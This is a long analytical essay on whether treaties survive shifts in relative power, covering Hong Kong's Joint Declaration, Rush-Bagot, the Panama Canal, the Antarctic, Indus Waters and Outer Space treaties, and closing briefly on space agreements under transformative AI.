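China's case begins with the wording of paragraph 3, in which China alone "declares" its policies, without addressing them to Britain. Xu argued that the main text mentions no British rights or responsibilities after the handover. Some parts of the treaty are indeed finished, including the return of the territory and the arrangements for British rule until 1997. According to Ku, some people in the Chinese government had argued for years that the treaty's legal force ended when the Liaison Group dissolved in 2000, a reading he finds deeply implausible.

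The difficulty for China is paragraph 7, in which both governments "agree to implement the preceding declarations" and the annexes. Paragraph 8 makes the annexes equally binding. Michael Davis, a former law professor at the University of Hong Kong, cited paragraph 7 in reply to Xu. The British White Paper of September 1984 stated that this paragraph made the whole agreement legally binding on both sides, and China signed three months later. The claim that the treaty was complete at the handover is weaker still, since the policies in paragraph 3 all applied to the period after it. Michael Wood, once the Foreign Office's most senior legal adviser, responded to the 2014 claim that the treaty could not be void because neither government had terminated it (South China Morning Post's *British MPs' inquiry into Hong Kong's post-handover affairs 'does not breach law'*).

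China might still be bound by the policies even if it is right to call them unilateral. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would end its atmospheric nuclear tests, although no other state had promised anything in return.

China has a stronger case when it denies that Britain has a right to supervise Hong Kong, since the treaty gives Britain no such power. But a party to a treaty can protest a breach without having the power to supervise the other side. The British government reports to Parliament on Hong Kong every six months, and these reports require nothing from China.

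Whether the Joint Declaration still binds China affects who decides what Hong Kong's autonomy means. If the promise of autonomy exists only in the Basic Law, the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, has the final say on its meaning. If the promise also exists in a treaty, China cannot use its domestic law to justify a breach under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which it joined in 1997.

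### The national security law

In June 2019, protests against a proposal to allow extradition to mainland China drew up to two million marchers. The British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, warned of "serious consequences" if China did not honour the declaration, and a Chinese spokesman accused him of "colonial illusions" (South China Morning Post's *China protests over British Foreign Secretary Jeremy Hunt’s warning*).

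On 30 June 2020, three years to the day after Lu's remark, the Standing Committee passed a national security law for Hong Kong, bypassing the city's legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life in prison. It lets the chief executive choose which judges may hear these cases and lets Beijing take over some of them. The Joint Declaration gave Hong Kong legislative power, independent courts and responsibility for public order. Hunt's successor, Dominic Raab, had argued that the plan conflicted with the treaty and with Article 23 of the Basic Law, under which Hong Kong is to pass security laws itself.

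The Hong Kong Government's *HK rebutes 10-nation statement* (2026) gives the usual defence that every sovereign state has an inherent right to make national security laws, that Britain and the United States have strict ones, and that rights must operate within the law. This is a fair argument for having some such law, but it does not explain why Beijing could write the law itself, since the treaty reserved only foreign affairs and defence to the central government.

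In March 2021 China also rewrote Hong Kong's election rules. The new system cut the directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and required a committee to vet every candidate. The treaty is less specific about elections. It required a legislature "constituted by elections", but not that every seat be directly elected, and it allowed the chief executive to be chosen through "consultations". Britain therefore had to rely more on the treaty's general promise of autonomy. The other members of the G7 joined Britain in condemning the change.

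Raab called the new rules the third breach in under nine months, after the security law and a November 2020 decision that let the government remove elected legislators. Britain has since considered China to be in "ongoing non-compliance" with the treaty (UK Government's *Radical changes to Hong Kong's electoral system*). The UK Government's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* for the first half of 2021 dates this finding to 13 March and counts one earlier breach, in 2016, the year Britain concluded that a Hong Kong bookseller had been taken to the mainland against his will.

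### Britain's response and the position in late 2026

In *2021 Statement on Electoral Reforms in Hong Kong*, made three days before the finding, the minister for Asia, Nigel Adams (2021), listed what Britain had already done. It had suspended its extradition treaty with Hong Kong, extended its arms embargo on mainland China to the territory, and opened an immigration route for British nationals overseas, a status many residents had kept from before 1997. The immigration route has mattered most, since well over 100,000 people have used it to move to Britain. It helps people leave Hong Kong but gives China little reason to reverse the breach.

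The United States imposed the heavier economic penalty in July 2020, when President Trump declared a national emergency over Hong Kong and ended much of its special trade treatment. The declaration lapsed in July 2026, and Hong Kong officials linked this to trade talks between Beijing and Washington, according to The Standard's *US ends Hong Kong national emergency* (2026).

The prosecutions have continued. In February 2026 a court sentenced Jimmy Lai, a newspaper founder and British citizen, to 20 years in prison. In March new legislation gave the police wider powers in security cases to demand passwords, restrict travel and seize property. After Britain described both in a report on 22 October, China lodged a diplomatic protest and told Britain to stop publishing such reports (Infobae's *Pekín acusa a Londres de injerencia por críticas en informe* (2026)). In November, after the activist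 Joshua Wong received a ten-year sentence, the foreign ministries of ten countries, including the United States, called on China to honour the declaration (FCDO's *Statement on the sentencing of Joshua Wong* (2026)). Hong Kong's government replied that the matter was purely China's internal affair.

### Why China reinterpreted the treaty instead of leaving it

China had no lawful way to withdraw from the Joint Declaration. The treaty has no exit clause, so announcing a withdrawal would have openly repudiated it. That would have been awkward, because in the same treaty Britain agreed to return Hong Kong. China does not think its sovereignty depends on British consent, and ending the treaty would not undo the handover. Still, by interpreting the handover as the treaty's whole purpose, China keeps the part it values.

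Ku remarked in 2017 that the declaration had not been much of an obstacle to Chinese control and that it was unclear what China gained by denouncing it. Because no court can rule on whether the declaration still binds China, China can act as if it does not, without settling the legal argument. States can do the same with any treaty that has vague terms and no court to rule on them, as with much of space law.

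Openly leaving the treaty might have hurt China economically, because Hong Kong can trade as a separate customs territory only if other governments agree to treat it as one. Davis noted that China had taken the treaty to the world's leading capitals and asked governments there to do so. The Japan Times (2017) reported that Lu's remark had raised doubts about China's other international agreements, and Xu's softer version followed within days. The timing suggests that the ministry had noticed the reaction, though nobody has shown that Xu spoke because of it.

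China's conduct since then fits this explanation, as it has largely kept the promises that bring in foreign money and broken those that protected its critics. Britain's March 2026 report found that Hong Kong still had a high degree of economic and financial autonomy, and that a record year for share listings had strengthened its position as a financial centre, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. The report also found that rights and freedoms were still eroding.

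The growth of China's economy is only part of the cause. China rejected any British role after 1997 when it was much the poorer country, and Hua's language in 2014 fit that position. The security law followed the largest protests since the handover, not a sudden change in relative power, and a poorer China might have responded to those protests the same way. Relative power explains more about Britain's response. Britain had no force it could use and no remaining obligation it could suspend, and China's economy was more than four times the size of its own. By 2021 Britain had found China in breach four times, but none of its measures restricted ordinary trade with the mainland.

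## Agreements that outlasted a change in relative power

The Joint Declaration, Germany's disarmament terms and the unequal treaties attract attention because, in each case, a party stopped accepting the agreement. Four other agreements have better records. The Antarctic Treaty and the British-American limits on warships on the Great Lakes are still in force. The United States handed over the Panama Canal as promised, though its president now disputes the result. India kept the Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan for almost 65 years before declaring it "in abeyance" in 2025.

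### Warships on the Great Lakes

After the War of 1812, Britain and the United States had rival fleets on the lakes along the Canadian border. John Quincy Adams, the American minister in London, warned that an arms race on the lakes would tend "to war and not to peace" (History News Network). In 1816 Secretary of State James Monroe proposed that each side keep one ship on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes (*Rush-Bagot Agreement*, The Canadian Encyclopedia).

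Richard Rush and Charles Bagot reached their agreement in an exchange of notes in April 1817. According to The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Rush-Bagot Convention*, the agreement limited ships to 100 tons and gained the authority of a treaty when the Senate consented to it in 1818. Under the text published by Global Affairs Canada, either side could end the agreement on six months' notice.

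The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American output was about a third of Britain's in 1820, roughly equal to it in 1870 and more than twice as large in 1913. China gained only slightly more on Britain after 1984, but did so in three decades rather than nine.

The only attempt to leave the agreement came in the autumn of 1864, after Confederate agents based in Canada seized steamers on Lake Erie and raided a town in Vermont. Secretary of State William Seward gave six months' notice that the United States would end the agreement, but cancelled it before the period was up. By then the Confederacy was close to defeat and the Canadian authorities had acted against the raiders. The notice clause had allowed the United States to protest lawfully and then reverse its decision. In *Mr. Seward to Sir F. Bruce*, Seward confirmed to the British minister that the agreement would continue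 unless one side gave a fresh six months' notice.

Neither side kept strictly to the Rush-Bagot limits on warships on the Great Lakes. Britain used vessels over the permitted size after the Canadian rebellions of 1837, and in 1843 the United States launched the *Michigan*, an iron steamer several times that size. Later governments adjusted the agreement by consent. In notes from 1946, reproduced by the Naval Marine Archive, Canada and the United States accepted training ships on the lakes if each told the other about them in advance.

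American growth probably made the agreement easier to keep. With a much larger population and a long land border, the United States could threaten Canada without warships on Lake Ontario, so it gave up little by accepting the limits. Relations with Britain also improved after the two countries settled their Civil War disputes in 1871, and it is hard to tell how much this helped the agreement survive.

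### The Panama Canal

A 1903 treaty gave the United States control "in perpetuity" of a ten-mile-wide strip of Panama. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties to replace it. One transferred the canal to Panama at the end of 1999. The other, which has no end date, requires Panama to keep the canal neutral and open to ships of all nations. The Senate approved each by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than required, and added a condition that the United States could use force to reopen the canal if it closed.

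Panama could not have forced the United States to hand over the canal. In December 1989 the United States invaded the country to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega, and briefly controlled all of it. It then withdrew the invasion force and still handed over the canal in 1999, as agreed.

The United States was already overwhelmingly stronger than Panama when it signed the canal treaty in 1977. The case is therefore better evidence of whether a dominant power will keep a promise to give up something valuable than of what happens after a power shift. The promise was easier to keep because the largest American aircraft carriers no longer fitted through the locks and a hostile population could have made the canal very hard to run. It also helped that the treaty spread the transfer over two decades, with Panamanians taking on more of the work each year, and that the United States kept passage for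 its ships, which was what it mainly wanted.

The new claims began on 21 December 2024, when Donald Trump, then president-elect, called the Panama Canal's transit fees "exorbitant" and threatened to demand the canal's return (La Estrella de Panamá, *Trump insiste en vincular a China con el Canal de Panamá*, 2026). In 2025 he alluded to using the military to control it (Semana, *Donald Trump lanza advertencia a China sobre el control del Canal*, 2026). In July 2026 he said in a speech that the United States should never have given the canal up and would not let China take it over (ANI, *Trump: US Won't Let China Take Over Panama Canal*, 2026).

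Panama has run the canal since 1999, but a subsidiary of the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison held the contract for ports at both ends until Panama's Supreme Court ruled the contract unconstitutional. On 4 December 2026, Trump claimed to have ended his adversaries' control of the canal, according to Newsroom Panama's *As for Chinese Influence Over the Panama Canal, Trump insists he Eliminated* (2026). La Estrella de Panamá notes that he did not say which actions had achieved this.

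So far the United States has neither renounced the Panama Canal treaties nor retaken the canal, but its threats of repudiation brought concessions. In 2025 Panama left China's Belt and Road investment programme and agreed to let American troops train on its territory. Panama had not become stronger or weaker, but China's rise had made the canal matter more to Washington.

### Antarctica

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them. Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. Under Article IV, nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new one. The treaty also bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and lets the states with voting rights inspect any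 station at any time.

Since the Antarctic Treaty was signed in 1959, the Soviet Union has collapsed, Britain and Argentina have fought a war over the nearby Falkland Islands, and China has become the world's second-largest economy. No party has withdrawn. The treaty adapts to new powers better than most because a state earns a vote by doing substantial research in Antarctica, whereas the Washington Naval Treaty fixed Japan's naval rank in its text. China joined in 1983, gained a vote two years later and now has five stations there.

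Withdrawing from the Antarctic Treaty is possible but slow. Since 1991, thirty years after the treaty took effect, any voting party has been able to request a review conference under Article XII. If the conference approves an amendment and the parties fail to ratify it within two years, a state can give two years' notice of withdrawal. No government has requested a conference.

The parties added to the Antarctic Treaty. In 1988 they finished a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions, but it never took effect because Australia and France refused to ratify it. The Madrid Protocol of 1991 banned mining altogether. The ban does not expire, but from 2048 any voting party may call for a review. Lifting the ban would require wide agreement and a new legal regime for mining.

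The claimants gave up little by accepting the freeze, since hardly anyone could live on or profit from the land. Nobody has yet shown that Antarctic minerals are worth extracting, so no government has had much to gain from breaking the mining ban. The treaty's rules on fishing have been harder to extend. For years China and Russia have blocked new marine reserves proposed under a related convention, which they can do without leaving it.

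### The Indus Waters Treaty

The partition of British India in 1947 left India upstream of Pakistan on the rivers that water much of Pakistan's farmland. In 1960 the World Bank helped the two countries agree on the Indus Waters Treaty, which gave India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers, within limits on design and storage. Article XII keeps the treaty in force until both governments ratify another treaty to end it.

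The Indus Waters Treaty lasted through wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999. TRT World's *Indus Waters Treaty* reports that after an attack on Indian soldiers in 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that "blood and water cannot flow together", but he did not suspend the treaty.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India said it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. India's formal letter also repeated an older claim that circumstances had changed, and accused Pakistan of refusing to renegotiate. The Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) reprints the letter and notes that India never invoked the general rules on suspending treaties.

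The court was already hearing a case that Pakistan had brought in 2016 over the design of Indian dams. India considers the court illegally constituted and takes no part. In June 2025 the court ruled that it could still hear the case. It relied partly on a 1972 International Court of Justice judgment in another case between India and Pakistan, which held that a state could not disable a treaty's clause on disputes by declaring the treaty suspended. Otherwise, no court could test whether the suspension was lawful. In August 2025 the court held that India must as a general rule "let flow" the western rivers, according to Dawn's *Govt hails Hague court's award saying India must 'let flow' waters*, and in May 2026 it ruled on how much water a plant may hold back.

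On the main question, the court ruled unanimously on 31 August 2026 that the Indus Waters Treaty "remains fully in force". Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) lists sovereignty, alleged terrorism, changed circumstances and armed conflict among the grounds the court rejected. The judges also found that the treaty did not oblige Pakistan to negotiate changes, and saw signs that Pakistan had been willing to discuss them, according to Daily Pakistan's *Blow to India as Hague Court keeps Indus Waters Treaty fully alive*.

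An international court ordered India not to raise parts of the Ratle dam on the Chenab above set levels until 90 days after a separate neutral expert decides whether the dam's design is lawful. The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* describes the expert's work as discontinued, but the court expects his decision in July 2027.

India answered that the court's pronouncements would have "no effect" on its projects (Latif, *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*, 2026). Its government said again in November that its position had not changed. On 22 November a Pakistani minister visiting New Delhi said he would discuss the treaty if India formally invited him to (Nhân Dân, *Pakistan đề nghị Ấn Độ thảo luận về Hiệp ước*). Earlier that month the chairman of Pakistan's Senate had said that Pakistan would treat any blocking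 of its water as an act of war (Arab News, *Pakistan won’t allow water to be used as ‘instrument of geopolitical pressure’*, 2026).

India cannot yet stop the rivers because its reservoirs are too small to hold the summer meltwater, and Vatsa (2026), in *India-Pakistan Water Row*, judges that large-scale storage or diversion is years away. But India no longer shares river data, and it can fill and empty its dams when it likes. Pakistan told the court that India almost certainly caused sharp swings in the Chenab's flow in May and June 2025 by flushing one reservoir.

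### Power or a security crisis?

The Pahalgam attack explains when India made its announcement, but it can't be the whole explanation, because India had kept the Indus Waters Treaty after deadlier attacks, including the one on Mumbai in 2008. India had also been pressing for changes to the treaty for about two years before Pahalgam, according to SCC Online's *Indus Waters Treaty*.

Changes in relative power don't easily explain India's handling of the Indus Waters Treaty. The sharpest shift came in 1971, when Pakistan lost a war and, with Bangladesh's independence, more than half its population, but India kept the treaty. India's economy later grew from roughly five times the size of Pakistan's in 2000 to about ten times by 2024, at market exchange rates. Most of that gain had happened by 2019, when a bombing in Kashmir killed 40 Indian paramilitary police. Modi responded with air strikes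 but left the treaty in place.

The most plausible explanation is that India's growth and the attack both contributed to the suspension. As India grew, it needed more hydroelectric power and became more confident that it could withstand criticism. Its requests for new terms failed because the treaty requires Pakistan's consent, and Pakistan had little reason to give up water. The attack then made suspension popular in India. This resembles the pattern in investment treaties, where greater power mattered mainly when a party already had a grievance.

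The bargain also left Pakistan exposed. Pakistan gave up the eastern rivers by 1970, after a transition period in which India helped to pay for replacement canals, but India's duty to limit its use of the western rivers has no end date. Pakistan, like Britain after the handover of Hong Kong, therefore has little left to withhold if India stops complying.

### Comparing the survivors

| Agreement | Change in relative power | Main restraint on the stronger side | Lawful exit | Position in late 2026 |
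|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush-Bagot, 1817 | United States overtook Britain | Few, small warships on the lakes | Six months' notice | In force |
| Panama Canal, 1977 | Little; the United States was already dominant | Giving up the canal | None from the neutrality treaty | Transfer complete, but disputed by Trump |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Soviet collapse, rise of China | No bases or new claims | Only after a failed amendment | In force |
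| Indus Waters, 1960 | India pulled further ahead of Pakistan | Limits on dams on the western rivers | Only by a new treaty | In force according to the court; "in abeyance" according to India |

*The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions*, a doctoral dissertation by Choi (2021), compares the Concert of Europe, the system of consultation among the great powers after 1815, with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and NATO to explain why some institutions last. Choi expects a great power that has gained strength to demand new rules or flout the old ones, so institutions should last best if they contain only one great power and mainly restrict minor ones. The Concert had several great powers, all bound by its rules, and collapsed in the Crimean War. The non-proliferation treaty mainly stops minor powers from acquiring nuclear weapons, and NATO has one great power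 protecting dependent allies. Both outlasted the Cold War.

The four agreements fit this theory poorly. All of them restrain the stronger side, and the Antarctic Treaty binds every great power. Choi's argument implies that they should have been fragile, but only the Indus treaty has clearly broken down, and that took decades. The findings may be compatible because Choi studies institutions that deal with states' survival, while warships on Lake Ontario and claims to Antarctic ice were never matters of survival. Choi also uses a generous standard, counting an institution as effective if its members cooperate in good faith, even if they fail to solve the problem.

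The clearest common feature of the more durable agreements is that the stronger party had little to gain by breaking them. The Indus treaty restricts something India increasingly wants, and the canal came into dispute again once Washington began to see it as part of its rivalry with China. Having a lawful way out does not distinguish the agreements that survived from those that failed, because the Rush-Bagot Agreement, which survived, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which did not, both allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. Being able to adjust the terms seems to help more. Canada and the United States reinterpreted their agreement, and the Antarctic parties added a protocol, whereas India and Pakistan could not agree on any change. But states may find it easy to adjust terms because little is at stake, so the two features are hard to separate.

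Four cases cannot show which features help an agreement survive a change in relative power. They are well known partly because they lasted, and another four might suggest different features. One hardly involved a shift in power between the parties, and another has largely stopped working. Any list of common features drawn from these cases will fit them, so the fit is weak evidence that those features helped. The surviving agreements could also still fail. The Indus Waters Treaty was a standard example of a durable agreement until India put it in abeyance in April 2025.

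## Where existing space rules could give way

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 borrowed the idea of keeping a region free of territorial claims from the Antarctic Treaty, but is much easier to leave. It has 118 parties, including every state with nuclear weapons. No party has withdrawn, but several governments have found ways around its limits or those of related agreements.

### What binds states now

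The table summarises the main rules in the Outer Space Treaty (1967), formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*.

| Subject | Rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Territory (Article II) | No national appropriation of space, the Moon or other celestial bodies | No mention of extracted resources |
| Weapons in orbit (Article IV) | No nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | Conventional weapons |
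| Weapons on the Moon (Article IV) | No military bases, weapons tests or manoeuvres | Soldiers may take part in peaceful work |
| Interference (Article IX) | Consultation before an activity that may harm others' activities | No procedure if consultation fails |
| Inspection (Article XII) | Access to other parties' stations on the Moon, with advance notice | Satellites |
| Exit (Article XVI) | One year's written notice | No reasons needed |

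Lawyers disagree most about mining. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty rules out national appropriation "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Supporters of mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. Critics reply that a company that empties a small deposit has used up the place as well as the resource. The text allows both readings, and no court has authority under the treaty to choose between them.

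In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) call the treaty a weak legal instrument because it has no real enforcement and no way to settle disputes. Inspection is also weaker than in Antarctica, because there are no stations on the Moon yet and nobody has a right to inspect satellites.

### Leaving by notice

Unlike the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty lets a state leave without giving any reason.

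Saudi Arabia is the only state to have left any of the five United Nations space treaties. On 5 January 2023 it gave notice that it would leave the 1979 Moon Agreement. According to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*, parties to the treaty promised to set up an international system for lunar mining once mining was about to become feasible, and to share the benefits equitably. The United States and the Soviet Union never joined. An American intelligence memorandum of 1971 described the Soviet draft as "largely … a time consumer", meant to keep a United Nations committee busy.

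Saudi Arabia signed the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring the Moon, less than six months before it gave notice that it was leaving the Moon Agreement. It gave no reason for leaving. Finnigan (2023), writing for the group For All Moonkind, suggests that the cause may have been the agreement's limits on mining. But Australia and Mexico belong to both, and Australia has told the United Nations that it sees no conflict between them.

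A shift in relative power doesn't explain Saudi Arabia's exit from the Moon Agreement well. Saudi Arabia had not overtaken the other parties in space, and it was probably moving closer to the United States. The exit is also weak evidence about the consequences of leaving a stronger treaty, because none of the leading space powers was a party to this one. The legal scholars at McGill feared that one more departure could end the agreement, but the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* still listed 17 parties in January 2025, one fewer than before Saudi Arabia left.

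A United States or Russian withdrawal from the Outer Space Treaty would matter far more. In February 2024 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, denied American reports that Moscow might withdraw, according to MeteoWeb's *Trattato sullo Spazio extra-atmosferico, la Russia smentisce ritiro* (2024). The United States has recently been readier to leave long-standing agreements. In January 2026 President Trump moved to take the country out of the main United Nations climate treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1992, and out of dozens of international bodies. It is legally unclear whether a president can do this alone, according to Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg's *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (2026). The failed lawsuit over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty suggests that courts would be reluctant to stop him.

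Some Americans already want to leave the Outer Space Treaty. In January 2026, Blaze Media's opinion article *Trump's space order shows why the Outer Space Treaty must go* argued that the treaty was a Cold War product that neither allows sovereignty nor restrains America's rivals, which is close to claiming that it has outlived its purpose. The article responded to a December 2025 executive order on commercial development in space, which did not announce a withdrawal from the treaty.

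Withdrawing from the Outer Space Treaty would release the United States from its bans on claiming territory and putting nuclear weapons in orbit, but it would give Russia and China a reason to leave too. Many lawyers also consider the ban on territorial claims customary international law, so it might still bind a state that had left the treaty. A government that mainly wants its companies to mine the Moon has easier options than withdrawal.

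### National laws

In 2015 the United States passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which lets US citizens own and sell resources they extract in space. The act states that the United States is not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since done the same. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* explains that countries are writing these laws to fill gaps where international rules are unclear.

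When Congress took the Kiowa reservation in 1900, its statute plainly conflicted with the treaty's consent rule. The 2015 law relies on the absence of any mention of resources in the Outer Space Treaty, so whether it breaches Article II depends on how the treaty should be interpreted. An American court would probably apply the law even if it did, under the later-statute rule. Other states would keep their rights under international law but would have no court in which to assert them.

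In 2026 Russia told the United Nations that it would no longer report its military satellites under the Registration Convention, according to Space.com's *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*. The convention, which the United Nations adopted in 1974, requires its parties to report basic facts about each satellite they launch, including its orbit and general function. The first satellite Russia left out was Kosmos-2600, launched in February 2026.

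Russia cited a national law, which UA.News' *For the first time in 60 years, Russia has stopped reporting* identifies as Federal Law No. 206-FZ of 7 July 2025. The law exempted the defence ministry from giving such information to other Russian agencies. A domestic law is no defence under the Vienna Convention, to which Russia is a party. Jonathan McDowell, the astrophysicist who noticed the change, said the Russian filings did not acknowledge any conflict.

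Russia's share of world space activity had been falling, so growing power does not explain this change. The war in Ukraine is a more likely cause because it made secrecy more valuable. The practical loss is limited, since other countries can still track the satellites and guess which ones are military.

### Reading the treaty differently

The Artemis Accords turn the American view of mining into a shared position. Signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II, as quoted in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*. The United States and seven partners signed in October 2020. The Accords had 24 signatories by mid-2023 and have since passed 40.

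The Artemis Accords are not binding, and signatories promise to report their mining and help develop international rules. But the Accords let signatories mine first and use their experience to shape the rules later, while the Moon Agreement can be read as requiring an international system before mining starts.

Under the Vienna Convention, later practice can affect how a treaty is interpreted if it establishes the agreement of the parties. McGill scholars Wedenig and Nelson raise this possibility without taking a position on it. The Artemis Accords probably fall short for now, since most parties to the Outer Space Treaty, including China and Russia, have not signed them. Even so, dozens of governments that share a reading have a stronger case than China had when it alone reinterpreted the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. The Accords say that extracting space resources does not "inherently"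 constitute national appropriation, which leaves room to argue that some mining does, for example if it excludes everyone else from a site.

Amending the Outer Space Treaty would be harder than reinterpreting it. Under Article XV, an amendment takes effect once a majority of parties accept it, but it binds only those that do. A state that benefits from the treaty's gaps can therefore reject any amendment that would close them.

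### Safety zones and keep-out zones

The Accords also provide for safety zones, areas around a lunar operation where another party's activity could cause harmful interference. The state running the operation announces the zone, and others are expected to coordinate with that state before entering. The zones are meant to be temporary and to respect the free access that Article I guarantees.

A safety zone makes sense because a lander's engines throw up dust and rock that can damage nearby equipment. But a zone could work like a territorial claim if its holder never ended it. A zone with a radius of two kilometres covers about 12.6 square kilometres, a tiny part of the Moon's 38 million. Near the south pole, however, some ridges with almost constant sunlight are only a few hundred metres across, and one zone could cover a whole ridge.

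In July 2025 NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to speed up work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon. He warned in the directive that the first country to put one there could declare a "keep-out zone" and hinder American plans. His concern was China and Russia, which plan a joint reactor, but the United States could also declare a zone if it arrived first. Barentine and Venkatesan think the Outer Space Treaty encourages such a race, because latecomers must avoid interfering with existing operations.

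### Weapons in orbit

In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed that the United States had deployed weapons in space but did not describe them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026). On 1 December Trump said the country was testing weapons there and was ahead of Russia and China, according to Fakti's *Zakharova Rejects Claims of Russian Nuclear Weapon in Space*. The planned Golden Dome interceptors would add many more. If these weapons are conventional, Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty does not clearly prohibit them, so a state can keep adding them without leaving the treaty or openly breaking it.

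Space weapons are also hard to define. In 2022 a Chinese spacecraft grabbed one of China's own dead satellites and towed it out of its orbit. The same spacecraft could in principle move a rival's satellite.

Putting a nuclear weapon in orbit would plainly breach existing space rules. On 23 November 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Western intelligence services believed Russia could launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, by the end of the year. A month earlier the US Defense Intelligence Agency had said that Russia was developing such a satellite, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO intelligence warns Russia may launch nuclear-armed Sputnik-S satellite in December*. The head of US Space Command has estimated that a nuclear explosion in space would disable about a third of the satellites in low Earth orbit within hours or days.

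There are good reasons to doubt that a launch is close. The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig considers one extremely unlikely, according to Cooperativa's *Inteligencia occidental alerta sobre posible despliegue de un arma nuclear rusa* (2026). The political scientist Nico Lange called the story psychological warfare and noted that similar reports had circulated for years (Deutschlandfunk's *Satellit mit Atomsprengkopf?* (2026)).

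If Russia did launch such a weapon, the other parties would have few ways to respond. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned that almost no countermeasures would be effective once the satellite was in orbit. The United Nations Security Council could hardly act, because Russia has a veto. The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne reported that Russia used its veto in April 2024 against an American and Japanese resolution on keeping nuclear weapons out of space, and that 13 of the 15 members supported the resolution while China abstained.

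Western forces depend more on satellites than Russia's do, so an explosion that damaged every country's satellites could temporarily help Russia. A state that is falling behind in space may therefore be the most tempted to break this rule.

### Who could act first

Launch capacity is highly concentrated. SpaceX carries nearly 80 per cent of payload sent into space and makes 94 per cent of American launches, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a June summary of research by Alessio Terzi and Stefano Marcuzzi. Much of that payload consists of SpaceX's own Starlink satellites. The lead is smaller by number of flights, though the United States still made more than half of launches to low Earth orbit in 2025.

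The US lead in space launch may grow. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a November podcast from a research group that studies rapid AI progress, discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of world launch capacity once its much larger Starship rocket is flying. This forecast depends on how quickly Chinese companies develop reusable rockets. The speakers also discuss whether the United States could use such a lead to lock rivals out of space. Those rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, or by attacking launch sites. One of the speakers, Avi Parrack, expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but not to use them.

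The country that launches the most will not necessarily reach the best lunar sites first. Barentine and Venkatesan think China is ahead in the race to return people to the Moon.

Much of the American lead also belongs to one company, SpaceX. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes the United States responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to supervise them. Terzi and Marcuzzi argue that no American government has a strong incentive to restrain SpaceX, because doing so would slow the country in its competition with China. They expect company decisions about safety zones and resource claims to start to look like acts of government. The US government similarly chose not to remove miners who moved onto treaty land in the Black Hills.

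### Why the treaty might hold

The Outer Space Treaty has lasted 59 years, through the Soviet collapse and the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Major powers still judge one another's conduct by it. In November 2026, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova responded to the Sputnik-S reports by saying Russia was complying with the treaty, while the German foreign ministry called any such deployment a serious violation, according to Fakti's *Zakharova denies*. The United States presents its mining law and the Artemis Accords as consistent with Article II. Even Barentine and Venkatesan, who think the treaty is inadequate, call it "functionally irreplaceable".

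This is evidence that governments see value in staying in the treaty, but they give up little by citing it. Zakharova also pointed out that the treaty has no way to verify compliance, and Russia stopped reporting its military satellites in the same year.

The treaty's age is better evidence of durability for some rules than for others. Both superpowers could have put nuclear weapons in orbit from the start, and nobody has confirmed that either did so after 1967. They had limited reason to, since missiles on land and in submarines were cheaper and easier to control. In 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could send a warhead through part of an orbit. American officials had already accepted that this would not violate the treaty, because the warhead would come down before completing a full orbit.

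The ban on territorial claims has faced no comparable test because no state has been able to hold or profit from land on the Moon, but that may be changing. In May 2025 the US Department of Energy agreed to buy lunar helium-3, a rare gas that some estimates value at $20 million per kilogram, for delivery by 2029. The purchase relies on the American reading of Article II, and a small delivery might draw little protest. The ban will face a harder test when two states want the same site.

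## Whether a space agreement made before an AI-driven shift in power could hold

The Outer Space Treaty's ban on territorial claims has lasted partly because nobody could have profited from breaking it. Some researchers expect that to change with transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up research and production enough to change economies and military balances within years. Such AI could make space resources valuable and put one country or company far ahead of the others in acquiring them. The researchers are much less sure that an agreement made beforehand could bind that country or company.

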